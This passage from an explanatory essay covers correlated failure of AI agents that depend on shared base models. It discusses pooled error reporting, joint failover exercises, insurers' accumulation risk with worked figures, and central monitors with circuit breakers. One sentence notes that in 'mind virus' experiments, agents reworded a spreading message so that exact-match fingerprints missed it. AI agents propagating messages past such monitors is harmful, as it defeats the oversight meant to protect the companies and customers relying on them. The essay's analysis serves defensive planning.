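To measure shared failure, companies would need to report only how many conversations and errors they had each hour with each model version. They would not have to share the conversations themselves. But they would have to agree on what counts as an error, and the provider would have to tell them when a version changed.

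*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers get much more detailed data from model providers and cloud companies. The data would include the model version, how often safety filters block requests, which tools each agent calls and how developers structure their instructions. Insurers would mainly use it to set prices and check each customer's safeguards, but it could also reveal faults that customers share. Some cyber insurers already receive data about their customers' security from cloud companies. For AI agents, the paper predicts that frequent audits will come first and shared data later.

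The study also calls for a shared database of incidents. One model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from aviation workers. In Europe, financial supervisors have introduced a system for sharing information about cyber incidents and threats, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. But the fault in the example would not have appeared in an incident database, because nobody at the three companies would have thought there was an incident to report.

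Companies may also keep quiet about faults they do notice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that developers won't volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, so governments will have to require some disclosure. Insurers may also hold back their claims records, because each may see them as an advantage over its rivals. But the paper argues that claims data soon loses its value because AI changes so quickly, and that nearly all insurers would gain more by sharing it.

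### Rehearsing the loss of a provider

Companies can each test whether their agents switch to a backup model, but passing separate tests does not show that they could all switch at once. Suppose 50 companies use provider A and keep provider B as a backup. B is normally 80% full, and each company would use another 1% of its capacity. If the companies run their tests on different days, B never goes above 81%, and every test succeeds. If A failed, all 50 would switch to B at once, and demand would reach 130% of its capacity.

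In a joint exercise, the companies would switch away from A a few at a time during an agreed hour, while B and the gateway companies recorded traffic, delays and errors. The organiser could stop the exercise when B reached 95% of its capacity, which in this example would be after 15 companies had switched. The exercise might also show that B's service depends on a supplier that A owns, a dependency the companies could not discover from their contracts.

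*Underwriting the Agent Economy* states, without citing evidence, that most developers keep a backup ready with another provider. If so, a lot of traffic could switch providers within minutes of a failure. The study recommends that companies standardise software for spreading traffic across providers. Most of its proposals for preparing insurers involve paper scenarios, which cyber insurers have used for years to model large cloud outages. These scenarios put no customers at risk, but their results depend on the links their designers already know about.

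A live exercise has drawbacks too. Some customers would get slower or worse answers, and providers could add machines for the day if they knew the date. Gateway companies could also collect the same measurements during real failures, if they had agreed beforehand to compare their traffic.

### What insurers call accumulation risk

Insurers have a financial reason to pay for some of these measurements, because one cause could produce claims on many policies at once. They call this accumulation risk.

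Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing £100,000 because its agent fails. Claims will average £1 million a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer will get more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years, so £2 million is nearly always enough to pay a year's claims. If all the companies depend on one model that fails one year in 100, the average is still £1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £100 million when the model fails. If investors want a 10% annual return on the money they set aside for claims, the cost of that return rises from £200 to £10,000 per policy, on top of the average claim of £1,000.

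Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, similarly conclude, without these figures, that a price covering the worst case would be more than customers would pay. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no product that publicly offered cover for losses that hit many insured companies at once because a base model failed. Their evidence comes mainly from public materials such as advertisements and regulatory filings, which may not match the contracts. They also had no data on the frequency or cost of claims, because none of the insurers selling AI cover had published enough.

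For now, insurers limit accumulation risk by capping AI policies at tens of millions of dollars and excluding some failures of model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The retailer's insurance for its agent could therefore exclude an outage that also affects thousands of other companies.

These exclusions could still produce useful evidence, because applying one requires an investigator to decide whether a mistake came from the base model or from the developer's own software. The study suggests running the same request on the base model alone, then checking the developer's instructions and documents. Pooled results from these investigations would show how often the base model caused the mistake, which most status pages do not show. But few claims will be large enough to justify an investigation, and an investigation is possible only if the developer has kept detailed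 logs.

Leung and colleagues compare six ways of spreading the losses. They expect the simplest to come first, such as contracts in which providers cover some of their customers' legal costs. Later options include pools shared by several insurers, catastrophe bonds and government support. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose money if a specified event, called a trigger, happens, such as a hurricane of a certain strength. No one has agreed on a trigger for AI, because the length of an outage may be a poor measure of the losses. Losing an agent for three hours at night, for example, might cost furniture retailers almost nothing. Records that matched outages to losses could help insurers choose a better trigger.

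The largest figures in this debate are forecasts, and none measures how often agents fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites McKinsey's estimate of a $5 trillion market for purchases by AI agents in 2030 and Gartner's forecast that agents will handle more than $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028. It also describes a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage reduces economic output by several trillion dollars. The paper judges from the evidence that accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expects this to change quickly. Three of its authors, including the lead author, work for a company that sells AI insurance and develops one of the safety standards the paper compares.

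### Objections to a central monitor

A complete map of dependencies would help attackers choose targets, so the monitor would have to restrict access to it, as European supervisors do with their registers. The monitor could also answer narrow questions, such as how many hospitals depend on a given cloud region, without releasing the map. Keeping the map secret would not hide every target, since attackers found Drift and LiteLLM without such a map.

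Pooling logs of agents' conversations would put customers at risk, because the pool would contain far more passwords and keys than the Cloudflare support records that attackers copied through Drift. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymising incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem", which seems right for hourly error counts. Contagion is harder to detect from anonymised data, because a monitor can't recognise a spreading message from counts alone. Companies could share coded fingerprints of messages instead of the text, but a fingerprint that matches only exact copies would fail once agents reworded the message, as they did in the experiments on mind viruses.

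False alarms would be common if the monitor were too sensitive. Suppose it tracked 50 model versions and sent an alert whenever any one version's errors reached a level expected by chance in one hour out of 210. It would raise a false alarm about every four hours. Waiting for a second consecutive bad hour would reduce this to about one every five weeks, but alerts about real faults would come an hour later.

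If companies responded automatically to a false alarm, thousands of agents might leave a healthy provider at once and overload another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes "circuit breakers" that would slow down or isolate whole groups of agents when their behaviour looked abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading. A circuit breaker that acted by mistake would cause the kind of joint failure it was meant to prevent. Sending alerts first to the model provider and a few affected companies would give people time to check them, but it would also add another delay.

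The monitor could also be unavailable when companies needed it most, as Downdetector was for many people during Cloudflare's outage in November 2025. Several independent monitors on different clouds would reduce this risk, provided that agents could keep running without any of them. But if the retailer, the pharmacy and the taxi firm each reported to a different monitor, each monitor would record a rise that looked like noise. To avoid this, each company would have to report to at least two monitors, or the monitors would have to exchange their totals.
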